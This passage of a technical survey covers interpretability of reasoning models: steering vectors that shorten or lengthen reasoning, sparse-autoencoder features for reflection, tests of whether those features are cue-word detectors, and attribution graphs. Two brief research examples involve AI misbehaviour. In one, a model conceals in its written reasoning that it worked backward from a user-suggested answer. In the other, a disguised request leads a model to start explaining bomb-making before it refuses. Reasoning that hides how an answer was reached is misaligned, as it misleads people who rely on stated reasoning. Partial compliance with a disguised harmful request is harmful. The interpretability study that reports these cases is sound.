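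They also report a gain of 5.44 points on the shortest 5% of responses. This figure is hard to interpret because the edit changes which responses are the shortest. For the Llama model on the hardest MATH problems, accuracy in this group rose by 17 points. If the group had contained the same responses before and after the edit, that alone would have raised overall accuracy by 0.85 points, but overall accuracy rose by only 0.42. Average length rose only about 3.5% in the two larger models and fell by 6.7% in the smallest.

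### Which problems can spare the tokens

There is a lot of apparently unnecessary reasoning to remove. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) estimated when R1-Distill-Qwen-7B became confident of the correct answer. The median was about 1,650 tokens, but the same traces ran to a median of about 3,700. The extra reasoning turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 21.0% of problems and rescued a wrong one on 5.1%. Always stopping at the best moment would therefore have raised accuracy from 66.4% to 82.3%. Nobody can apply such a rule without knowing the correct answers, so this is a ceiling and not a method. (Early exit, covered with the probes, is a practical attempt at it.)

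A fixed vector can remove some of this excess reasoning on easy problems. Sheng and colleagues greatly reduced reasoning on the easiest MATH problems and on 100 general-knowledge questions without losing accuracy. Vitenko (2026) found in *VERS* that shortening reasoning is more likely to lower accuracy on harder problems.

Vitenko built the vector using two trained models, one that describes an activation in words and another that rebuilds an activation from a description. At 35 points where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt, Vitenko edited the description to predict that the solution would continue. The vector is the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions, so it is closer to a backtracking direction than to a pure length direction. During generation, the method adds the vector at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens.

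On GSM8K, this cut token use by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On MATH-500, it cut token use by 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points in every model tested, including one with 235 billion parameters. At full strength on hard problems, the smallest model also switched into Chinese in 37% of traces.

*Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast for SEAL. With R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, SEAL saved 26% of tokens on GSM8K with no loss of accuracy. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, it saved 19%, but accuracy fell from 41.2% to 32.7%. With Qwen3-14B, however, accuracy on OlympiadBench rose slightly, from 60.6% to 62.3%.

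Training on shorter traces may avoid some of the damage. Du and colleagues used their length direction to sample shorter traces from a model, then fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. For a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, this shortened traces by 16% on average and lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 81.3%. Here accuracy fell more on easy problems, dropping 2.2 points on GSM8K with 31% fewer tokens, while it did not drop on AIME 2024 with 13% fewer. In the same comparison, the reinforcement-learning method LASER-DE cut length by 56% and scored 80.9%, so a length direction is not the most efficient way to save tokens.

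### One vector over thousands of tokens

The effect of a fixed steering vector accumulates over a trace, which may explain much of the damage on hard problems. If steering adds a 0.5% chance of stopping at each paragraph break, the chance of stopping too early is $1 - 0.995^{20}$, or 9.5%, for a problem that needs 20 paragraphs, and 63% for one that needs 200. Real steering is less regular, since raising the closing tag's logit has little effect where the tag is very unlikely. But a strength chosen on short problems can easily be too high for long ones.

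A model steered towards longer reasoning may never stop. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes a test on an 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning switched off, the researchers added the average difference between the two modes at every token. Accuracy on AIME rose from 19% to 60%, but 24% of responses hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens. At half that strength, the model wrote about as many reflection words as a version trained by reinforcement learning, but its accuracy was 29%, compared with 43% for the trained version. Longer and more reflective text was therefore not enough to match the trained version.

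*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports a safe range of steering strengths for a direction linked to stopping. Steering at small strengths changed the length of the reasoning smoothly and shifted accuracy by only about 1%. At large strengths, the extra text was no longer meaningful computation, and the model often fell into loops.

Li and colleagues instead adjust the steering at every step. Their method, ReBalance, measures confidence as the geometric mean of the highest next-token probability at each position in a step. This is confidence about the next word, not about the answer. They treat low, fluctuating confidence as a sign of overthinking, and high, steady confidence as a sign of underthinking, meaning that the model may settle on an answer too soon. The steering vector $v$ points from the average activation in underthinking steps to the average in overthinking steps. At the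 first token of step $s$, the method adds $\alpha_s v$, where

$$\alpha_s = \text{sign}(c_s - \tau)\; B_s \tanh|c_s - \tau|.$$

Here $c_s$ is the step's confidence, $\tau$ is a high-confidence threshold, and $B_s$ sets the strength. The method pushes the model to commit when confidence is below the threshold, and uses the same vector with the opposite sign to push it to explore when confidence is above the threshold.

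ReBalance reduced tokens by 2.6% to 35.4% across four models and nine benchmarks, and accuracy never fell. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 89.8% to 92.6% with 22% fewer tokens. Using a fixed weight instead shortened traces only by lowering accuracy. Removing the extra push to explore from the 1.5B model lowered its accuracy on OlympiadBench from 43.9% to 39.4% but hardly affected GSM8K. This part of the method therefore matters mostly on hard problems.

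The token savings are more convincing than the accuracy gains. The largest gains are ten points, which is three problems on AIME or four on AMC, a 40-problem competition set. Baselines also vary between studies. Sheng and colleagues measured 92.2% for the same 7B model on MATH-500 without steering, which is almost as high as ReBalance's result.

*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) replaces the single vector with a region. Efficient steps cluster in activation space, and the method moves activations back when they leave the cluster.

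*Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses many vectors. The researchers took uncertain points in traces for 200 problems and sampled 32 possible next steps at each one. A language model judged which steps made progress, and the researchers computed directions from the unproductive steps to the productive ones. They grouped these directions by the activation at the start of the step. During generation, the method intervenes only when the next token is unusually uncertain. It finds the group closest to the current activation, picks one of that group's vectors and applies it until the step ends, using more strength when the uncertainty is greater.

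The method is meant to find correct solutions in fewer attempts, not to shorten traces. On six mathematics benchmarks, it raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy from 70.6% to 74.6% and the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts from 78.6% to 84.4%. When the researchers removed components one at a time, the largest loss came from no longer matching the vector to the current activation, which lowered the four-attempt score by up to 5% in relative terms. This is some evidence against using a single vector for a whole trace, although the method's vectors represent progress rather than length.

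But a single direction can shorten traces with little loss of accuracy if the model applies it at the right time. Jayabahu and Adeleke built their direction by comparing activations before and after a model becomes confident of the correct answer. Constant steering with it made traces 31% shorter but reduced accuracy from 72% to about 56%. They then trained the model's earlier layers to reproduce the steered activation only after the point where the model could already give the correct answer. After training on just 24 problems, the model used about 24% fewer reasoning tokens on five unseen benchmarks, with accuracy within about two points of the original. Problems with more unnecessary reasoning got larger cuts (a correlation of 0.70). The same training with a random direction made traces on AMC 3% longer. They tested only one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

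Detecting the right time to steer a model doesn't guarantee better steering. Vitenko trained a probe to predict, at each paragraph break, whether the model was about to make a check that would correct a wrong answer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84, but neither of two selective versions of the steering method improved the trade-off between length and accuracy.

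## Sparse features for reasoning, and tests of what they mean

Researchers found every direction in the last two sections by choosing a comparison, such as backtracking against other sentences or long traces against short ones. A sparse autoencoder needs no such comparison, but its dictionary for a reasoning model has tens of thousands of features, and researchers still have to decide which ones relate to reasoning. They usually judge by the words on which a feature is active, and a feature chosen this way may represent only those words.

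### Dictionaries for reasoning models

*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, released the first public dictionaries for a full-size reasoning model. Goodfire trained two autoencoders on DeepSeek-R1's activations, one using general reasoning problems and the other using mathematics. Some of the features correspond to typical behaviours of reasoning models, such as backtracking.

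Researchers usually steer with features like these by adding a feature's direction from the first token of the response. This failed at the start of R1's trace and worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats the stock opening as part of the prompt. The location of R1's attention sinks, which are tokens with far stronger activations than normal, gives this some support. They usually appear at the beginning of a response, but in R1 they appear towards the end of the opening.

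Steering a feature more strongly in an ordinary model exaggerates the behaviour until the text becomes incoherent. Goodfire was also surprised to find that strongly steering some R1 features instead returned the model to its original behaviour, and the text became incoherent only at even higher strengths. Its working hypothesis is that the model detects the disturbance and corrects for it. Goodfire had not studied either effect systematically.

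Later releases cover more models but have less to do with reasoning. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, six of which are base models. Each autoencoder has roughly 33,000 to 131,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active per token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and adds dictionaries for attention and MLP outputs, but it trains them on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Dictionaries trained on ordinary text may lack good features for reasoning traces (see the first section).

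### Features chosen by nearby words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on activations from layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used a billion tokens, half from chat and half from R1's reasoning traces. With about 85 features active per token, the autoencoder explains 84.2% of the variance in the activations.

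To find the relevant features, they first made a list of words. They compared R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems, kept words that were much more frequent in the traces, dropped those common in ordinary books, and settled on ten that signal uncertainty, reflection or exploration. Each feature then gets a ReasonScore:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i, D_R)}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_R)}\, H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu(i, D_{\neg R})}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_{\neg R})}$$

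$D_R$ contains the tokens from two before a listed word to three after it, and $D_{\neg R}$ contains all the others. $\mu(i, D)$ is the average activation of feature $i$ on the tokens in $D$, so each fraction is the feature's share of all activation in that set. The entropy $H_i$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, and $\alpha$ is 0.7.

Suppose a feature accounts for 1% of the activation near listed words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it responds equally to all ten words, $H_i$ is 1 and the score is 0.009. If it responds equally to only two of them, $H_i$ is 0.30 and the score is 0.0033. If it responds to only one, the score is −0.001. The formula therefore excludes features that detect a single word, but a feature that detects any word on the list would still score high.

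Galichin and colleagues took the 200 highest-scoring features and read the texts that activated each one. They judged that 46 of them tracked uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model with these features one at a time, adding the feature's direction at twice its maximum normal activation. For four of these features, the table shows percentage accuracy (by majority vote over four answers), followed by thousands of reasoning tokens.

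| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3 / 12.4 | 93.2 / 3.9 | 50.0 / 7.9 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7 / 14.7 | 95.4 / 4.1 | 52.0 / 8.5 |
| 16778 | 56.7 / 14.1 | 94.0 / 4.7 | 51.0 / 9.0 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7 / 12.0 | 95.0 / 3.6 | 53.0 / 7.5 |
| 3942 | 56.7 / 11.1 | 93.0 / 3.4 | 46.5 / 6.7 |

The paper's abstract reports 2.2% better performance and 20.5% longer traces, but these MATH-500 figures come from different features. Feature 4395 raised accuracy by 2.2 points with traces about 5% longer, while feature 16778 made traces 20.5% longer and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME (four problems out of 30) from feature 61104, came with slightly shorter traces, so longer reasoning can't explain it.

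The MATH-500 gains are probably too high, because the researchers selected features and reported results on the same benchmark. They tried all 46 features, kept the nine that helped most, and also kept feature 3942 because it shortened traces. Of the other features, 29 made little or no difference and eight lowered accuracy by up to 4%. The table compares steering with no steering, but not with steering along a random direction of equal size. Ward and colleagues found that even random noise makes this same model write "Wait" somewhat more often.

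Galichin and colleagues also asked when the features first appear. They trained an autoencoder on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary text, and checked which of the 46 features matched one of its directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. None did. They then continued the autoencoder's training with different data. 4% of the features had a match when they added reasoning traces, none did when they used the reasoning model's activations on ordinary text, and 51–60% did when they made both changes. They conclude that the features emerge only with reasoning fine-tuning.

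This seems to conflict with the finding of Ward and colleagues, on the same pair of models, that the base model already has a direction related to backtracking. However, an autoencoder gives a direction its own feature only if that helps to reconstruct the activations, so a weak direction can exist in the base model without appearing in its dictionary. Ward and colleagues also worked at layer 10, not layer 19. And the test favours the last condition, because the 46 features came from an autoencoder trained on the same model and the same traces. Even there, two fifths or more of them failed to reappear. (Transcoder adapters, covered in the next section, are another way to isolate what fine-tuning added.)

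### Features chosen by their effect on the text

A feature that is active near "Wait" may not influence what the model does next. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore selected features by their effects. They wanted to make a model adopt one of five strategies on demand: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, checking an answer by another method, or exploring a hypothesis.

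To select features, they first apply the logit lens to the decoder directions of all 65,536 features and keep a feature if at least two of the ten tokens it promotes most are keywords for the strategy. This leaves fewer than a hundred. The model then continues 50 partial traces for 512 tokens, with and without steering by each remaining feature, and GPT-4o judges whether the steered text shows the strategy more clearly.

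On new problems, a panel of three language models compared steered and unsteered text. The chosen features succeeded in 76% of cases on AIME and 87% on GPQA, averaged over strategies and two models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B. Difference-of-means vectors succeeded in 62% and 72%. The advantage varied a lot by strategy. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on AIME, it was 28 points for checking by another method but 2 for backtracking. Some of the advantage may come from the search, since its second stage picks the best of many candidates using the same kind of judgement as the test.

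Fang and colleagues also compared their first stage with ReasonScore. When each method proposed the same number of features, 61% of the first stage's features and 33% of ReasonScore's could control a strategy in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 52% and 27%. So most features that are unusually active near reasoning words were not shown to control the reasoning strategy.

They argue that their features do more than promote keywords, because directly raising the keywords' logits succeeded in only 41% of cases on AIME and 49% on GPQA. In one example, raising the logits made the model write "another" but keep testing values of $m$, whereas the feature made it look for a different approach.

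The main experiments are weak support for this argument because they steer at the last layer, where only a rescaling and the unembedding remain. An edit there can only change next-token probabilities, so it is itself a kind of logit boosting, with a weight for every token in the vocabulary instead of a few keywords. The layer comparison on Qwen3-8B is better evidence. Features from layers in the 20s worked about as well as those from the last layer, and an edit at that depth passes through several more layers before it reaches the logits.

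The paper also tests whether changing strategy corrects mistakes. The researchers collected wrong answers, appended "wait" to make the model continue, and steered it towards a strategy chosen by a separately trained selector. This corrected 33% of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's wrong answers on MATH-500, compared with 21% for "wait" alone. On AIME 2025 it corrected 6%, compared with 1%. All the starting answers were wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the same method would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

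### One vector per step

The dictionaries so far describe single tokens, but reflection and planning span whole sentences. The hybrid-model study averaged activations over each sentence, which dilutes brief signals. Two other methods get a vector for each step without averaging.

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents RISE, a method that uses the activation at the line break ending each step, on the assumption that it summarizes the step. The researchers generated traces for 500 MATH problems with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the line-break activations, without labels. To interpret the features, they had GPT-5 label steps as reflection, backtracking or neither, and noted which features were most active in each group.

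They averaged the features specific to reflection into one vector $w$ and changed its strength at the end of every step. On AIME 2025 problems, the model averaged 90.5 reflection steps with no change to the vector. The average fell to 73.6 and then 58.6 as they suppressed the vector more strongly, and rose to 131.0 and then 166.9 as they amplified it. The same vector also worked on GPQA-Diamond and logic puzzles.

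The vector comes from the final layer, where a change at a line break can affect the text only through the next token, which is the first word of the next step. The change can make "Wait" or "Alternatively" a less likely opening, and the rest of the step follows from that word. The regular response shows that this is an effective way to control reflection, but it gives little information about how the model decides to reflect.

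Zhang and colleagues also searched for a behaviour that has no obvious keywords. They looked for the combination of features that made next-token predictions least uncertain and called it a confidence vector. As with ReBalance, "confidence" here refers to the next token, not the answer. On AIME 2025, applying the vector cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9 per problem, and the model solved one fewer of the 30 problems.

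Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, changed what the autoencoder has to reconstruct. An encoder reads the earlier steps $C_k$ and the current step, and compresses what it has read into a sparse vector $\hat{h}_k$. A decoder gets $C_k$ and $\hat{h}_k$ and has to write out the current step, token by token:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(t_i \mid C_k, \hat{h}_k, t_{<i}) + \lambda \|\hat{h}_k\|_1$$

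Because the decoder has access to the earlier steps, the vector needs to store only what is new. For example, if one step ends with an area of 84 and the next halves it, an average of token features over the second step would include whatever represents 84, but the step-level vector can omit 84 and record just the halving.

As a check, the researchers decoded a step's vector in the context of a different problem. Language-model judges found almost no trace of the original problem in the result. They then trained small classifiers to predict properties of a step from each kind of feature:

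| Features | Step correct, GSM8K | Step correct, MATH-500 | Step follows logically, MATH-500 | Step-length error, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer or average) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% | 28.0 |
| Token features, last token | 72.4% | 86.8% | 60.6% | 29.1 |
| Token features, combined by a transformer | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% | 25.8 |
| Step-level, from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 2.1 |
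| Step-level, from Llama-3.2-1B | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% | 2.0 |

The step-level features are clearly better at predicting whether a step follows from the earlier ones. They predict correctness better on the easier benchmark but slightly worse on the harder one. They also predict step length almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the decoder needs information about where a step ends to reproduce it.

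The encoder reads the finished step, so the experiment can't support Yang and colleagues' inference that language models are partly aware of whether a step is correct before they write it. The encoder also starts as a copy of the language model but is then trained separately, so its features describe how a new network compresses the text, not what the original model computed. Neither of the two starting models is a reasoning model. The vectors are also not very sparse, with about 260 of 896 entries (29%) active in the Qwen version.

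### Three criteria and two tests

These studies find features that go together with reasoning text, and several of them can change it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, asked what else would have to be true before anyone called such a feature a reasoning feature. They set three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity:** it is active on text that contains reasoning and much less active on other text.
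- **Non-spurious correlation:** it stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases like "therefore" or "let us consider".
- **Semantic invariance:** it stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words.

They began by collecting candidates that met the first criterion. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each of 1,000 pieces of reasoning text and 1,000 pieces of ordinary text, mostly from the web, all cut to 64 tokens. They measured the gap between the two kinds of text with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the 100 features with the largest gap.

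The researchers tested the second criterion by injecting tokens. For each candidate feature, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most, then inserted a few into ordinary text, for example three tokens in a 64-token passage. They tried eight ways of inserting them and kept the one with the strongest effect. They called a feature token-driven if its activation rose by a $d$ of at least 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5 to 0.8, weakly token-driven from 0.2 to 0.5, and context-dependent below 0.2.

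They ran the procedure in 22 configurations of model, layer, dataset and ranking method. The following five illustrate the spread, with each count out of 100 features. The s1K dataset contains mathematical traces, and General Inquiry contains reasoning on many subjects.

| Model and layer | Dataset | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | s1K | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
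| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | s1K | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | s1K | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General Inquiry | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | General Inquiry | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

The paper's headline result is that inserting a few tokens activated 45–90% of candidate features across the 14 main configurations. The range widens to 43–96% when the additional models and ranking methods are included. These figures count weak effects. Only 23–66% of candidates in the main configurations were strongly token-driven, and almost none were in Gemma-2-2B.

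For Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, the insertions raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text, so a minority of very strong activations accounts for much of the match in means.

The next test, for semantic invariance, covered the surviving features, or a random 20 where more than 20 survived. Google's Gemini 3 Pro used each feature's activations to hypothesize what the feature detects, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. A false positive is text without reasoning that activates the feature to more than half its maximum on the reasoning samples. A false negative is a paraphrase of reasoning text that lowers the activation to below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each, and received the measured activations after each round.

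None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations passed, nor did any of the 126 in the others. One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on a passage about multiplying 63 by 400 in two stages. Gemini's explanation was that the feature detects words like "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text, and Gemini activated it with instructions for packing china.

A comparison by Ma and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In the Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 candidate features chosen from mathematical traces were also in the top 100 chosen from general traces. Features for reasoning itself should have appeared on both lists.

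### Why sparsity may favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect this. Imagine that an activation during reasoning has two parts. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always lies along the same direction $v_1$. The other is everything that differs between one piece of reasoning and the next, spread evenly over $n$ further directions:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{1}{n} I_n\right)$$

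Suppose the autoencoder's dictionary contains exactly these directions, so that without a sparsity penalty it could reconstruct $h$ perfectly. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best code moves every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue pays this price once. The rest of the activation pays it $n$ times, and its coordinates get smaller as $n$ grows, because the same total energy (squared length) is spread over more of them. The theorem bounds the share of this energy that survives:

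$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|z_{\text{rest}}\|^2}{b^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

With a penalty-to-signal ratio $\lambda/b$ of 0.5, every coordinate loses $0.25b$. The last column uses an exact formula from the proof and shows that the true loss is greater than the bound.

| Dimension $n$ | Typical coordinate | $u$ | Bound on recovered energy | Exact value |
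|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25b | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.125b | 2 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 144 | 0.083b | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

A cue as strong as the rest of the activation ($a = b$) keeps three quarters of its length and 56% of its energy, regardless of the dimension. A sparse code keeps what is the same in every piece of reasoning and discards what varies in many small ways, so a researcher looking for features that separate reasoning from other text will find the cue.

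The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that reasoning is spread evenly over all $n$ directions. Sparse autoencoders are based on the opposite assumption, that only a few directions matter at any moment. If the same energy were in four of the 144 directions, each coordinate would be $0.5b$, half of each coordinate would remain, and the code would keep 25% of the energy instead of 0.04%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for reasoning.

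A similar theorem for Top-K autoencoders is weaker in practice. With 50 active features, as in Fang's dictionaries, the bound exceeds 1, and is therefore uninformative, until the dimension reaches about 850. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how autoencoders train.

### Replies to the critique

Defenders of reasoning features can point to steering. If adding a feature makes a model reflect more and solve more problems, the feature seems to do more than detect a word. Ma and colleagues answer that a feature for "wait" would have the same effect, because writing "wait" makes the model continue, and it then reasons as it already tends to. This is a fair answer to most of the evidence above, particularly the steering at the final layer. Fang's results from earlier layers are harder to explain this way, although the researchers also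 picked those features for promoting keywords.

The paper's own steering experiment adds little evidence. It amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B, which is not a reasoning model. The abstract describes the changes as minimal, but amplifying one feature lowered accuracy on GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6%, well below chance. That drop suggests the steering damaged the model, which can happen with almost any direction.

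Suppressing features has the same problem. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) weakened the three most active features in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B during its reasoning. The model's mathematical formatting deteriorated, and suppressing one feature led to longer, repetitive text with more self-monitoring phrases. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting are tightly coupled. But they chose the features by total activation, which favours general-purpose features that are active on most tokens. Weakening those would probably harm any kind of text.

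A stronger objection is that the criteria are too strict. Word choice is part of how a model reasons in text, so a feature that represents a change of course might well respond when someone inserts "Wait" into a web page. The counterexamples are also debatable. Instructions for packing china in a sensible order involve planning, which many people would call reasoning. One of the paraphrases for the same feature reads "Large number multiplication gets simpler with patterns like powers of ten", which appears to replace a calculation with a remark about calculating. If so, the paraphrase changes the meaning, and a drop in activation doesn't show that the feature lacks invariance.

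With ten rounds of feedback, Gemini might also have found counterexamples for features whose meaning nobody disputes. Running the same search on well-understood features, such as those for programming languages, would show how many good features the test rejects. Without that control, the score of zero out of 374 is hard to interpret. The token injections are the more persuasive half of the paper because they don't depend on anyone's judgement of what counts as reasoning.

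Ma and colleagues chose candidate features by comparing mathematical traces with web pages. These differ in subject, tone and notation as well as in reasoning, so the comparison was likely to pick up features for style. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B they used the dictionary that Galichin and colleagues had trained, but ranked its features by Cohen's $d$ and did not test the 46 features that Galichin's team had selected by ReasonScore and by hand. Those 46 features came from a word list, so many of them would probably respond to inserted words, but this has not been tested.

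R1-Distill-Llama-8B is also the only reasoning model among the six they studied, and it accounts for two of the 22 configurations. It learned by imitation, so there are no results for a model trained by reinforcement learning. Injection had some effect on 77% of its candidates on s1K and 59% on General Inquiry, which is within the range for the other models. Gemini examined 20 of the 23 features that survived on s1K and gave confident verdicts on only 14, the lowest share in the main configurations. The 64-token passages are another limitation for a reasoning model, because each holds about two sentences of a typical trace, too few to reveal a feature that follows an argument over several paragraphs.

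The tests examine one feature at a time, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features or mixed with cues inside a single one. RISE averages several features into its reflection vector, and the step-level vectors have hundreds of active entries. A classifier or steering vector built from many features could pass the tests even if each feature fails them alone, but it could also be a more elaborate word detector. Measuring the combined score under the same insertions and paraphrases would help distinguish these possibilities.

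## Tracing why a model writes "Wait" with attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces one predicted token back through the features that contributed to it. It can help explain why a feature that promotes "Wait" was active at one point in a trace and not at another, which finding the feature alone doesn't explain. When researchers applied the method to "Wait", the graph unexpectedly contained almost nothing that looked like doubt about the answer.

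### Building a graph for one token

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) starts by replacing a model's MLPs with transcoders. In an 18-layer test model, the version with 10 million transcoder features predicted the same top token as the original in only half of the cases where the next word wasn't obvious, so the researchers correct the replacement model in two ways for each prompt. They add an error term at every layer and token, equal to whatever the transcoders missed, and they fix the attention patterns to those from the original model's run. The corrected model reproduces the original's activations exactly on that prompt, though it may use a different mechanism.

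With attention fixed, a link's weight is the earlier feature's activation times a constant, as in the formula given above for transcoder features. Here the constant also covers routes through the fixed attention heads, so a link can run from one token to another, but the constant holds only for this text. The weights of a feature's incoming links add up to its input, so a feature with three incoming links of weights 3, 1.5 and −0.5 has an input of 4. Error terms have outgoing links but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error term stops there.

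Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute values of the weights and rescale them so that the links into each node sum to one. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node, along paths of every length, is

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I.$$

Researchers keep the nodes in the attribution graph with the most influence on the predicted token. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group features with similar meanings by hand.

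An attribution graph is a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing the features in the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In one successful case, Haiku had to work out cos(23423), which it can't do directly, and multiply the result by 5. The user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, a step that its written reasoning concealed. Suppressing the features involved moved the response away from 0.8.

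### What fixed attention hides

A graph with fixed attention shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to that token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph links the prediction to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that attention selected this token because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases their graphs are essentially useless.

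This is a bigger problem in a long trace. At token 1,100 a head can read from 1,100 positions, and much of the computation may go into choosing the right earlier line. Attention is also well suited to checking an answer, because a head compares positions when it matches queries with keys. Suppose a head can read from an earlier token P, which pushes towards "Wait" with strength 1, or from a token Q, which has no effect. The head puts a weight of 0.1 on P if the proposed answer is 70, and 0.9 if it is 71. Changing the answer from 70 to 71 therefore makes the push nine times as strong. But a graph of the trace with 71 would attribute the whole push of 0.9 to P and show no link from 71, because the method holds the attention weight fixed.

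Lindsey and colleagues found a case that resembles backtracking. A disguised request led Haiku to begin explaining how to make a bomb, but after one sentence it wrote "However" and refused. In the graph, features for the start of a new sentence helped promote "However". When the researchers switched these features off and kept attention fixed, the model mostly refused straight away, without the "However". When they let attention respond to the change, the model kept complying. The features therefore helped trigger the refusal through their effect on attention, which the graph did not capture.

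Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have a partial remedy. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of the residual streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of feature directions $v$ with activations $a$, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j \; v_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, v_j + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

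On a multiple-choice question, this showed that the heads were attending to features for "correct answer". The method still doesn't automatically explain why a head did not attend to the other positions, which is the harder question when there are thousands of them. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* proposes another decomposition, on the premise that researchers lack tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

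### Learning only what fine-tuning changed

The software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) lets anyone build attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, used it on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They didn't try to explain the whole model, only how its MLPs differ from those of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each layer they kept the base model's MLP and trained a small transcoder $T$, which they call an adapter, to supply the difference:

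$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{distilled}}(x).$$

Attention and embeddings come from the distilled model. The adapters have 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, or about 229,000 in total. The researchers trained them on 50,000 traces from QwQ-32B to match the distilled model's activations and next-token probabilities. The difference was much easier to imitate than a whole MLP. The five versions they trained averaged 0.1 to 10 active features per layer and token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders.

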